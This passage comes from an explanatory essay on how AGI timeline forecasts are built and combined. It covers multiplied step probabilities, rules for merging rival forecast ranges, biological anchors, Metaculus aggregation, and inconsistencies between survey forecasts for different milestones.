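Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and argued that they had avoided it. Their 46% for chips and power applies to a world on its way to transformative AGI, where companies build factories and power plants much faster than today. Their ordinary probability for that step was far lower. They also assumed that such a world would have higher risks from war, regulation and engineered pandemics, and a lower risk from natural pandemics. The dispute is therefore over whether they adjusted their ordinary probabilities enough.

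Some of the estimates look too close to present conditions. One reader pointed out that a war over Taiwan would matter less if chip production had already grown massively, presumably in many countries. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might be anchored too much to where factories are today. Another reader noted that the estimated chance of a depression, about 10% over 20 years, was close to the historical rate, although an economy in which AI was about to do nearly all work would be unusual.

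These corrections barely affect the result. Even if nothing could derail progress, the total would be 1.1%, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first five steps.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that progress on one of those steps can make up for a shortfall on another. Better algorithms need less computing power, so they can make up for expensive chips, and cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five bell-curve quantities is above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. The correct answer is 50%, but this method gives (½)⁵, or about 3%. Conditional probabilities do not fix this. If the five quantities are independent, 3% is the correct probability that all of them are above average, but the sum can be above its average even when some of them are not.

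Christiano later withdrew part of this criticism, because the paper's estimate of running costs already covers a wide range of possible computing needs, including AI that is far more efficient than the brain. He still could not tell what the separate steps for algorithms and learning were meant to add. A simulation would avoid the problem by sampling algorithm quality, chip prices and the other factors together, then checking whether each combination is good enough.

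A yes-or-no step also leaves out when the step happens, which may affect the probability of the next one. The authors doubted that AGI would learn every job quickly, because some skills require slow practice in the real world. Self-driving cars, for example, had taken longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. Sanders agreed that slow practice would not be an obstacle if the algorithms already existed, but said it would be if they arrived only a few years before 2043. The probability of the learning step should therefore be averaged over the possible dates for the algorithms. A model that adds up the lengths of the stages includes those dates.

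Sanders suggested that the biggest disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. Fast self-improvement would help with all five technical steps, as the easy world does in the example. Suppose it had a 20% chance of happening and made each step 80% likely. That scenario alone would contribute a 6.6% chance that all five steps succeed (0.2 × 0.8⁵), six times the authors' figure.

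The estimates date from June 2023, and most of the later evidence concerns the technical steps. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI was already speeding up AI progress considerably, which counts in favour of Christiano's view. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue makes it easier to pay for chips and power. Evidence on the learning step is more mixed, since GPT-5 scored zero for continual learning in Khoja and Hiscott's 2025 test. Progress in coding is much weaker evidence about cheap robots or the chance of a war. Sanders had said that he would consider AGI much more likely if self-driving cars could quickly learn to drive in new countries by 2030.

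### Too many routes

The opposite mistake is to list many routes to AGI, treat them as independent and conclude that one of them is bound to work. If ten research programmes each have a 20% chance of reaching AGI by some date, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

But the routes may share an obstacle. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be hard, so that each route has a 98% chance of failing, or easy, so that each has a 62% chance of failing. Each route still has a 20% chance of success overall. From the earlier calculation, all ten fail with a probability of 41%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. After nine failures, the tenth route's chance of success is less than 3%. Treating the failures as independent repeats the earlier error, because "every route fails" is also a list of ten steps.

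Attempts to correct a list can have the same problem. One reader of the 2043 forecast observed that it included five events that could derail progress but none that could put it back on track. He proposed three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that makes the missing discoveries, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. Giving each a 5% chance of restoring progress raised the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

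The 14% total is correct only if the three rescues are independent. If they would all happen in the same worlds, the total is only about 5%. The reader also conceded that a world that misses the target may miss it by decades, so progress could be harder to rescue than to derail. With a 1% chance for each rescue, the total is about 3%, which is still eight times the original figure, because a very small product is extremely sensitive to any route that the list leaves out.

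### Checking a list of steps

A reader can test a list without recalculating all of it:

1. For each step, ask whether the outcome could still happen without it. If so, add the probability of getting there another way.
2. Cover the second half of the list and imagine learning that everything in the first half has happened.
3. Decide how likely the outcome would then be, before looking at the remaining numbers.
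4. Multiply the remaining numbers and compare.

In the easy-or-hard example, five steps at 80% each multiply to 33%, but someone who has seen the first five steps succeed should give the last five an 83% chance of all succeeding. A gap like this means the listed probabilities are not properly conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For a list of alternative routes, the reader can do the same check by imagining that the first half have failed.

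The test can also show that a step is too vague to judge. Suppose that AI can learn almost any job, costs less than $25 an hour to run and has cheap robots to work with. The 2043 list gives a 46% chance that the supply of chips and power will then grow enough by 2043. That seems low if those conditions are met in 2033, because companies would have ten years and an enormous incentive to build. It seems high if they are met in 2041, because two years is very little time to build factories and power plants.

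## How are several forecasts merged into one range?

Merging combines rival forecasts of a single event, such as three people's dates for the automated coder, whereas the earlier sums added the lengths of successive stages. The merged range usually lies among the originals, but its width depends heavily on the rule for combining them.

### Matching the forecasts first

Merging makes sense only if the forecasts are for the same event under the same conditions. 80,000 Hours lists the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance: 2026 for the leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety (a team of very successful forecasters), about 2032 for published AI researchers, and 2047 for a panel of superforecasters. These years average to 2032, but that is not a forecast for any particular event, because the groups didn't share a definition of AGI. The company leaders gave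 no clear definition, the researchers meant machines that do every task better than humans, and Metaculus's definition included robotics. The superforecasters answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours doesn't calculate this average, and after giving some weight to every group it concludes only that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility.

Differences in forecasts' assumptions are easier to overlook than differences in their definitions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming no slowdowns. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so averaging them directly with forecasts that allow for slowdowns would be a mistake.

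For example, before merging Halstead's 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 with such a forecast, one would have to factor in the chance of a slowdown and a forecast for that case, as in the earlier TED-AI example.

Sometimes a forecaster doesn't state the condition. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. Zvi disagreed and put the chance slightly below 50%. He stated no condition for that figure, though he did for his next forecast, for the end of 2028. If his 2027 figure allowed for a slowdown, the two sides may disagree less than it seems.

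### Three rules

Suppose two matching forecasts have weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. There are three common ways to merge them:

- mixture: F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t)
- averaged percentiles: Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p)
- logarithmic pool: f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂

F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t, and Q(p) is the date at which that probability reaches p. The density f(t) is the probability per year around date t, and c is the constant that makes the total probability 100%. A mixture (or linear pool) averages the probabilities for each date, the second rule averages the dates for each probability, and the logarithmic pool multiplies the densities.

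If the two forecasters have independent evidence, one can multiply their densities without the exponents. This follows from Bayes' rule if both forecasters considered all dates equally likely before they saw their evidence.

Take one forecaster whose dates follow a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and another whose curve is centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 4. Their own 80% intervals run from 2027.4 to 2032.6 and from 2034.9 to 2045.1. With equal weights, the rules give these results:

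| Rule | 80% interval | Width | Chance of containing the date if the first forecaster is right | If the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 2028.3–2043.4 | 15.1 years | 80% | 80% |
| Averaged percentiles | 2031.2–2038.8 | 7.7 years | 28% | 37% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2028.8–2035.2 | 6.5 years | 73% | 11% |
| Independent evidence | 2029.7–2034.3 | 4.6 years | 54% | 7% |

Averaging the percentiles gives a range that excludes both forecasters' medians. If one forecaster has the right distribution and the other is mistaken, this range will probably miss the date. Multiplying densities pulls the result towards the first forecaster, whose narrower curve gets more weight, and both versions have a median of 2032.

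The mixture is so wide because it includes the disagreement between the two forecasters. Its variance is the average of their variances (10) plus the variance of their central dates (25). Its median, 2033.3, falls in the gap between their 80% intervals, which runs from mid-2032 to late 2034. The chance of arrival in that gap is only 8% under the mixture, compared with about 28% under either averaged percentiles or the logarithmic pool. Both forecasters put that chance below 10%.

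The rules also give different results when a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive. If one forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance and the other gives it no chance, an equal mixture gives it 10%. Their 90th percentiles can't be averaged, because the first forecaster doesn't have one. A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, so the second forecaster's zero makes the combined chance of "never" zero. The same happens to any date that one forecaster considers impossible.

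### Merging three published ranges

With long-tailed forecasts, averaging percentiles doesn't always give a narrower interval than a mixture. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published three separate forecasts for the automated coder. The last two rows of this table merge them with equal weights, which the group itself did not do:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
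| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Averaged percentiles | February 2027 | December 2028 | May 2050 |
| Mixture (approximate) | early 2027 | autumn 2028 | about 2047 |

A mixture averages the forecasters' probabilities for a given date. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the coder would arrive by April 2030, Halstead a little over 60% and Lifland a little over 50%, so the mixture gives about 67%. The other dates in the last row are approximate because calculating them requires guessing the shape of each forecaster's curve between the published percentiles.

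Lifland's 90th percentile of 2070 makes the average of the 90th percentiles much later, but it has less effect on the mixture, which depends only on how much probability he gives to each period. Averaged percentiles, unlike a mixture, also depend on the scale. Averaging the logarithms of the waiting times instead of the dates would move the averaged 90th percentile from 2050 to about 2042.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's update found it odd that Kokotajlo and Lifland published divergent forecasts instead of persuading each other. Another replied that it was interesting in itself that people with similar information expected such different speeds. Publishing the forecasts separately preserves more information, because someone who saw only the mixture could not tell whether three people had each been very unsure, or whether one had been confident of an early date and another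 had given a forecast with a very long tail.

### Are mixtures too wide?

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler, 2013) compares two of these rules, averaging percentiles (also called quantiles) and averaging probabilities, which gives the mixture. It proves that the two merged forecasts always have the same mean, and that averaging percentiles never gives a larger variance than the mixture. In the example with two bell curves, both means are 2035, but the standard deviation is 3 years for averaged percentiles and 5.9 for the mixture. In tests on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation, averaging percentiles did better, including in cases where the mixture was already too narrow.

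It is unclear how far this result applies to AGI. The economists were forecasting familiar quantities at most a few years ahead, and they could learn from their mistakes. Their disagreements were more like random errors around a common estimate, and averaging can reduce such errors. People who disagree about AGI often have incompatible views of how it will be built, and a date halfway between their forecasts may not fit either view.

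Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting found a more basic problem with mixtures in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010). Their result is about the probability of a single event. If several forecasters are calibrated but give different probabilities, a weighted average of those probabilities is not calibrated. The average tends to be too cautious, because each forecaster lacks some of the others' information.

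Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 on general grounds, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that raises this to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 3.86, from 1:9 to 3:7, so together they raise the odds to about 1.65:1, or 62%. Averaging the two forecasts would give only 30%. Multiplying their odds would give about 16%, because it would count the initial 10% twice. If both forecasters had found the same piece of evidence, the right answer would be 30%.

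Gneiting and Ranjan later extended the argument to whole distributions. To see why a mixture of calibrated ranges is too wide, suppose a milestone's date depends on hardware and on new ideas. Their effects are independent, follow bell curves of equal width, and add together. One forecaster knows everything about the hardware and nothing about the ideas, and the reverse is true of the other. Each gives a perfectly calibrated range.

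The actual date is equally likely to fall at any percentile of each of the two forecasters' distributions, and the two percentiles are independent. The date's percentile in an equal mixture is the average of these two percentiles. The average is below 10 only if they add up to less than 20, which has a probability of 2%. It is above 90 with the same probability, so the mixture's 80% interval contains the date 96% of the time.

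Averaging percentiles would bring this down to 93%, which is still too high. If the two forecasters talked, they could work out the exact date. Asking forecasters what they know can therefore be far more useful than any rule for merging their ranges.

All of this assumes that the forecasters are calibrated, which nobody can show for AGI. If their ranges are too narrow, a mixture may correct the error because it is wider, but only when the forecasters disagree. If they hold the same view, the mixture will be too narrow as well.

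### Biological anchors

People also use mixtures to merge rival methods. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and she used six comparisons with biology as starting points:

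| Anchor | Basis for the amount of computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
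| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that training would take more computation than any of the anchors implied.

Each anchor gave a distribution for the computation needed, and she combined these in a mixture. She then estimated the largest training run that anyone could afford in each year, and how much the requirement would fall as algorithms improved. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of the mixture that would be affordable by then.

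A mixture suits this problem because at most one of the anchors can be right. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, so averaging their percentiles would give an intermediate amount of computation that neither anchor supports.

Cotra's best guess gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, a median of about 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100. But the anchors shared several inputs, such as future spending and the price of computing power, and weighting the anchors could not correct an error in a shared input. To address this, she also made forecasts under two other sets of assumptions. The aggressive set gave a 45% chance by 2036 and a median of 2040, and the conservative set gave a 2% chance by 2036 and a median of 2090.

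These alternatives were not the ends of an 80% interval, and she gave no probability that either was right. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now found the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

### Three methods for the automated coder

The AI Futures Project had a practical reason to stop relying on one method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the project's model since *AI 2027* had shifted its median forecast for full coding automation by three to five years and had mattered more than new evidence about AI.

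In April 2026 the group's forecasts still relied mainly on the time horizon, and Kokotajlo and colleagues reported a median of mid-2028 for his automated coder. By August the group had added methods based on coding uplift and revenue. The three methods are different ways of setting one number in the same model: the effective compute at which AI can replace a company's coding staff. The steps are roughly these:

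1. For the time horizon or revenue, choose the level that corresponds to an automated coder, and find the effective compute at which the trend reaches it.
2. For coding uplift, enter its present level and doubling time, and let the model work out the effective compute.
3. Run the model forward to see when AI companies reach that amount.
4. Combine the three resulting distributions in a mixture, using weights chosen by the forecaster.

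The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many AI benchmarks. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the AI Futures Project estimated that the index was rising 15 points a year. But the group expected revenue growth to slow soon, so it chose medians of five- to sevenfold a year for current revenue growth. A reader of the group's update trusted this method least, because adoption and generous financing can raise revenue even if AI's abilities stay the same.

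All three authors gave uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo gave it 49.9%, according to figures that a reader copied from the model's website into the same group of comments. Those figures put his 10th percentile for the automated coder at November 2026, his median at October 2027 and his 90th percentile at May 2031. The simple extrapolation of uplift with his median inputs had given May 2028, about seven months later than the October 2027 median, but it left out the acceleration that the full model includes.

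The methods can agree on a median and still differ greatly in their uncertainty. In February, Kwa warned in a note for METR that changing one input to the time-horizon method could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This input determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder, and Kwa suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to determine the input's value.

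A mixture preserves each method's uncertainty in proportion to its weight. Suppose the uplift method has half the weight and gives a 90% chance of an automated coder by May 2031, while the other two methods share the remaining weight and each give 70%. The mixture then gives 80%, so its 90th percentile is later than May 2031 even if all three medians are identical.

### Does agreement justify a narrower range?

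Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and took this as some reason for more confidence. But a mixture doesn't become narrower because its components agree. Each percentile of a mixture lies between the earliest and latest dates that its components give for that percentile, so if the three methods give identical distributions, the mixture is identical to each of them. Agreement only avoids the extra width that disagreement would have added.

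To justify a narrower range, one has to treat the methods as separate pieces of evidence and ask how closely their errors are related. If three equally accurate methods have bell-curve errors, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, averaging the three estimates multiplies the half-width by √((1 + 2ρ)/3). For methods that are each uncertain by 24 months either way, this gives:

| Correlation between the errors | Half-width after combining |
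|---|---|
| 0 | 14 months |
| 0.3 | 18 months |
| 0.6 | 21 months |
| 0.9 | 23 months |

Kokotajlo's final 80% interval, from January 2027 to April 2030, is 39 months long, while the interval the reader copied for his uplift method is 54 months long. That reduction would be justified if the methods had a correlation of about 0.3. The comparison is rough because his ranges are not bell curves and the other two methods may have had narrower ranges. He also described himself as only "slightly" more confident than the model. Still, 0.3 seems low for these three methods.

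One reason is that the three methods share the model's forecast of how fast effective compute will grow. The group put the leading ECI score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Suppose the methods gave 179, 181 and 183 as the score needed for an automated coder. At the current rate, AI would reach these scores in about 14, 16 and 18 months. If the index rose by only 10 points a year, it would take about 22, 24 and 26 months. The original three estimates would all be about eight months too early, despite agreeing closely with each other.

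The methods also rely on the same forecaster, Kokotajlo, and the same news about AI progress probably influenced each of his guesses. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs. The data also overlap, because the group used the ECI trend both to correct the doubling time of uplift and to extrapolate revenue.

Very close agreement between methods can be a sign of shared errors. If three methods were independent and each uncertain by 24 months either way, the chance that their central dates would fall within six months of one another would be about 3%. With a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, it would be about 25%. The methods could also be independent and more accurate than their wide ranges suggest, in which case Kokotajlo should be much more confident. The agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

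Kokotajlo counted a fourth method as further support. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*. Their preferred calculations, which average over categories of predictions, put measurable progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Kokotajlo's August forecast of mid-2027 for the automated coder assumed a pace of about 75%, and he calculated that 60% would give early 2028.

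The choice of average therefore shifts this method's result by several months, though he saw that result as confirming the others. The comparison also partly reuses evidence from the first method, since both use coding uplift. It adds something new by testing an old forecast against later events, but it isn't a fully separate fourth estimate.

An outside model would be stronger evidence. Kwa's model has a different structure from the AI Futures Model and has 8 adjustable inputs instead of 33. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is about 2032, but that is a different milestone from the automated coder. To merge the two forecasts, a forecaster would first have to use Kwa's model to estimate the date of something closer to an automated coder, or use the AI Futures Model to estimate when AI research will be 99% automated.

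In November, Lifland and colleagues compared an even larger set of methods for forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extended the recent pace of progress, another used employees' reports of how much AI helped them, and a third used Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated. Several relied on data from or about Anthropic, so if the company's figures were exaggerated, many of the dates could be too early at once.

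The group also filtered its model's existing simulation runs, without averaging forecasts. It kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, as it had inferred from METR's report. The median date in these runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave a later date, because growth in the remaining runs was slower than usual for runs that reached 1.7. Filtering combines the two observations within one model and accounts for how they are related in that model. But if the model is wrong, every remaining run has the same fault, and mixing in a different model might still be necessary.

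### How Metaculus merges its forecasts

For a question about a date, each Metaculus forecaster enters a full distribution, and Metaculus combines these distributions in a mixture. Its published rule uses only each person's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, forecast n gets a weight proportional to e^√n.

With 2,000 forecasters, roughly the number on the main AGI question, the newest 60 forecasts have about half the total weight, and the newest 200 have about 90%. The published date can therefore move quickly after news even if most people don't update their forecasts, and it mostly reflects far fewer opinions than there are participants. If one kind of forecaster updates faster after a dramatic announcement, that group can temporarily move the date.

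Like the AI Impacts survey's range, the crowd's range includes both each forecaster's uncertainty and the disagreement among forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reported the median of its experts' answers, so its date of 2050 describes a typical expert more than the whole panel. A few people with extremely late dates would barely affect that median, but they would lengthen the tail of a mixture. Some of the difference between published ranges comes from how the forecasts were combined, and would remain even if every group surveyed the same people.

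As with the expert surveys, adding more forecasters would not remove a bias that most of them share. 80,000 Hours suspects that people who forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI, and this might make the whole distribution too early.

Public dashboards sometimes merge forecasts that use different definitions of AGI. The AGI Timelines Dashboard from Goodheart Labs, for example, combines forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Manifold and Kalshi. The combined range then includes disagreement about what AGI means as well as uncertainty about the date, and no single future event could show whether the range was right.

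Metaculus can show different probabilities for the same event because it merges forecasts differently for different types of question. For yes-or-no questions, it publishes a weighted median of the forecasters' probabilities. For questions about dates, it uses a mixture, which averages them. Suppose three equally weighted people give AGI a 5%, 10% and 60% chance of arriving by 2030 in both questions. The yes-or-no question would show 10%, while the date question would give 25% by 2030.

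## When do forecasts for different milestones contradict each other?

Conflicts between forecasts for different milestones are harder to notice than conflicts between forecasts for the same event, because each milestone's forecast can look reasonable on its own. Probabilities are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended coherence in the 1930s with an argument about betting. He treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and superintelligence a 40% chance, although any superintelligence would also count as TED-AI. An opponent can sell the forecaster a superintelligence ticket for 40 cents and buy a TED-AI ticket from them for 30 cents. If superintelligence arrives by 2030,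 both tickets pay $1 and cancel out, so the forecaster loses the 10-cent difference in price. They lose the same amount if neither milestone arrives, and $1.10 if only TED-AI does.

A trap like this is possible whenever probabilities are incoherent, and only then. Coherence is only a minimum standard, since even a forecast that no AI will reach either milestone before the year 5000 is coherent. The argument doesn't require anyone to place the bets, so it would hold even if money were worth little after superintelligence.

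### Milestones in the wrong order

The strongest test uses only the order of the milestones. If milestone B cannot come before milestone A, the chance that B has arrived by a given date can't be higher than the chance that A has. Each percentile of B's forecast must therefore be at least as late as the same percentile of A's. If two forecasts assume the same conditions and break this rule at even one date, they contradict each other, whatever the dependence between the milestones.

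The AI Impacts survey seems to fail this test badly. HLMI requires machines that beat human workers at every task, and the full automation of labour requires the same for every occupation. If occupations consist of tasks, full automation should arrive with HLMI or before it, and its curve should never be below the curve for HLMI. In the 2023 wave it is far below:

| Chance of arrival | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
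|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

The 10% and 50% dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The others come from a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. The reanalysis puts the 50% date for full automation slightly earlier, at 2110. By 2051, the chance of HLMI is more than 50%, but the chance of full automation is only 20%.

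The fitting of curves to people's answers did not create this conflict. Adamczewski also gives the raw answers, and some of the questions were identical for both milestones:

| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability within 10 years | 18% | 6% |
| Average probability within 20 years | 35% | 12% |
| Median answer for the probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Median answer for the years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |

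A single person who bet at the panel's average 20-year probabilities would be certain to lose about 22 cents to de Finetti's opponent on each pair of tickets. But no respondent has to take that loss, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation. It assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average, and the difference almost certainly comes from the questions themselves.

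### Did the two groups answer the same question?

The survey paper describes the result as surprising and the reason for it as unknown. It notes that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Respondents who expected a war or another disaster might therefore have given later dates for full automation.

This can explain only a small part of the gap. If the assumption were the only difference, the chance of full automation within 20 years would be at least 35% multiplied by the chance of no major disruption. To get down to 12%, respondents would have to think that a major disruption to science in that time was about 65% likely. (This is rough, because it multiplies averages across people.)

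The questions also differed in what came before them. Before forecasting full automation, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have pictured more physical work when they read "occupations" than when they read "tasks". Or they may have forecast when companies would replace people, although both questions asked them to ignore adoption.

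Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggested that respondents might expect people to bar AI from at least one job, and wished the survey had asked clarifying questions. The occupations respondents named as likely to be among the last automated offer a partial check. Computing and mathematics jobs were the most common, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Computing jobs involve little physical work, and few people would expect a law to reserve them for humans. These answers fit better with the idea that respondents thought about jobs they knew well and saw how much AI still couldn't do.

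The panel's forecasts contradict each other if the definitions are taken literally. The paper is a little more cautious because it treats the relationship between tasks and occupations as debatable. A job could involve responsibility or coordination that no list of its tasks captures, but it is hard to see why that would add about seven decades when the tasks already include everything human workers do.

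The conflict has existed since the first wave, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers that survey, calls the two questions "logically similar" but gives a 50% date for full automation 122 years ahead. The gap remains in the latest wave, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts still isn't sure why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

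| Year of survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Difference | Ratio of the waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

(AI Impacts first reported 2059 for HLMI in 2022 and later recalculated it as 2060.) The forecast dates for HLMI and full automation have both moved closer since 2022, and the difference between them has nearly halved. But the wait for full automation is still about four times the wait for HLMI, so the smaller difference may not mean that researchers are becoming more consistent. By comparison, asking for probabilities instead of years roughly doubled the forecast wait for HLMI in 2023.

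Readers therefore get a very different picture of what researchers believe depending on which of the two dates they see. Adamczewski found that people had reported the HLMI date far more widely. He prefers to treat the questions as two wordings of one question and merge the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The last date is earlier than in either original curve because he also took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of their average. Merging makes sense only if both groups had the same event in mind, because otherwise the merged curve describes neither event.

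### Means that don't add up

The second test uses means. Because means always add, the mean date of B must equal the mean date of A plus the mean gap between them. Someone whose mean dates are 2032 for A and 2038 for B can't also forecast a mean gap of two years.

This test is exact, but forecasters can rarely use it. All the means have to be finite, which rules out any forecast that gives "never" some probability. Even finite means can be useless if a few values are enormous. In the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how many years it would take for full automation to reach a 50% chance. The mean answer was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70.

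The means must also cover the same cases. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, A arrives in 2040 and B in 2050. In the other, A arrives in 2090 and B in 2110. If a forecaster averages only the arrivals before 2100, the mean is 2065 for A and 2050 for B. B then seems to come 15 years before A, although it comes at least 10 years after A in both worlds.

### Medians that don't subtract

Medians don't have to add, so the difference between two medians can disagree with a direct forecast of the gap even if all the forecasts are coherent. Here are three equally likely worlds, with all times in years:

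| | A arrives in year | Gap | B arrives in year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second world | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Third world | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| **Median** | **3** | **2** | **8** |
| **Mean** | **4.7** | **3.3** | **8** |

The median dates for A and B are 5 years apart, but the median gap is only 2 years. The difference between the mean dates equals the mean gap, as it must. The same isn't true of the medians, because A's median is its date in the second world, while B's is its date in the first.

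In 2023, AI Impacts asked another group of survey respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of that. The reported median was 60%. Such machines would presumably have made every occupation automatable, so a typical respondent in this group thought full automation would probably follow HLMI within thirty years, if it had not already happened. The survey's 50% dates for the two milestones were 69 years apart, but the contradiction comes from the order of the milestones, not from that gap alone.

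Medians are still useful for checking order. If B cannot come before A, forecasts that give B an earlier median than A fail the first test.

### The same comparison inside one simulation

Tom Davidson's takeoff model from 2023 shows how far apart the two figures can be when the forecasts are certain to be coherent. Each simulation run gives a date for every milestone, so the model's gaps always match its dates. Takeoff here runs from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks. The model's published results include these figures:

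| | 20% automation | 100% automation | Difference between the dates | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 1.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 20th percentile | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |
| Median | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 80th percentile | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 11.5 years | 7.6 years |
| Mean | 2046.5 | 2051.5 | 5.0 years | 5.1 years |

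The dates are always in the right order, and the means agree to within a tenth of a year. The means seem to be calculated with every arrival after 2100 counted as 2100, so a perfect match would be a coincidence. But half of the runs have a takeoff of less than three years, while subtracting the medians would suggest that five years is typical.

The five years happen to be close to the mean takeoff length, which is much longer than the median because a tenth of the runs have takeoffs of at least 12.5 years. If later starts always came with longer takeoffs, the last two columns would be identical at every percentile. They differ by more than a factor of two at the 10th percentile, so much of the variation in takeoff length must be unrelated to when takeoff starts.

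Other milestones in the model have similar mismatches. For the automation of research and development, the medians are 6.2 years apart, but the median gap is 4.3 years. From powerful AI that falls short of AGI to AGI itself, the medians are 4.4 years apart and the median gap is 2.4 years. In all three comparisons, the difference between the medians is between 1.4 and 1.8 times the median gap. The model's forecasts are now outdated, but the same arithmetic would apply to any later model.

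### The puzzle on Metaculus

Metaculus has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI and the first general AI. A few years ago, the median forecasts were April 2026 for weak AGI and January 2031 for general AI, 57 months later. On a third question, about the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, the median was about 26. It seems odd that superintelligence would arrive before general AI.

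People noticed a larger apparent conflict earlier, when the median for general AI was 2038. That was 11 years after the median for weak AGI, but forecasters expected superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. Metaculus's list of questions from July 2026 gives medians of August 2028 for weak AGI and October 2032 for general AI. These are still about 50 months apart, so the forecasts would also seem to conflict today if the typical gap before superintelligence were two years.

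Suppose that general AI and superintelligence always arrive together. These three equally likely worlds reproduce all three of the older medians:

| | Weak AGI | Gap | General AI and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | October 2025 | 63 months | January 2031 |
| Second world | April 2026 | 26 months | June 2028 |
| Third world | January 2035 | 12 months | January 2036 |

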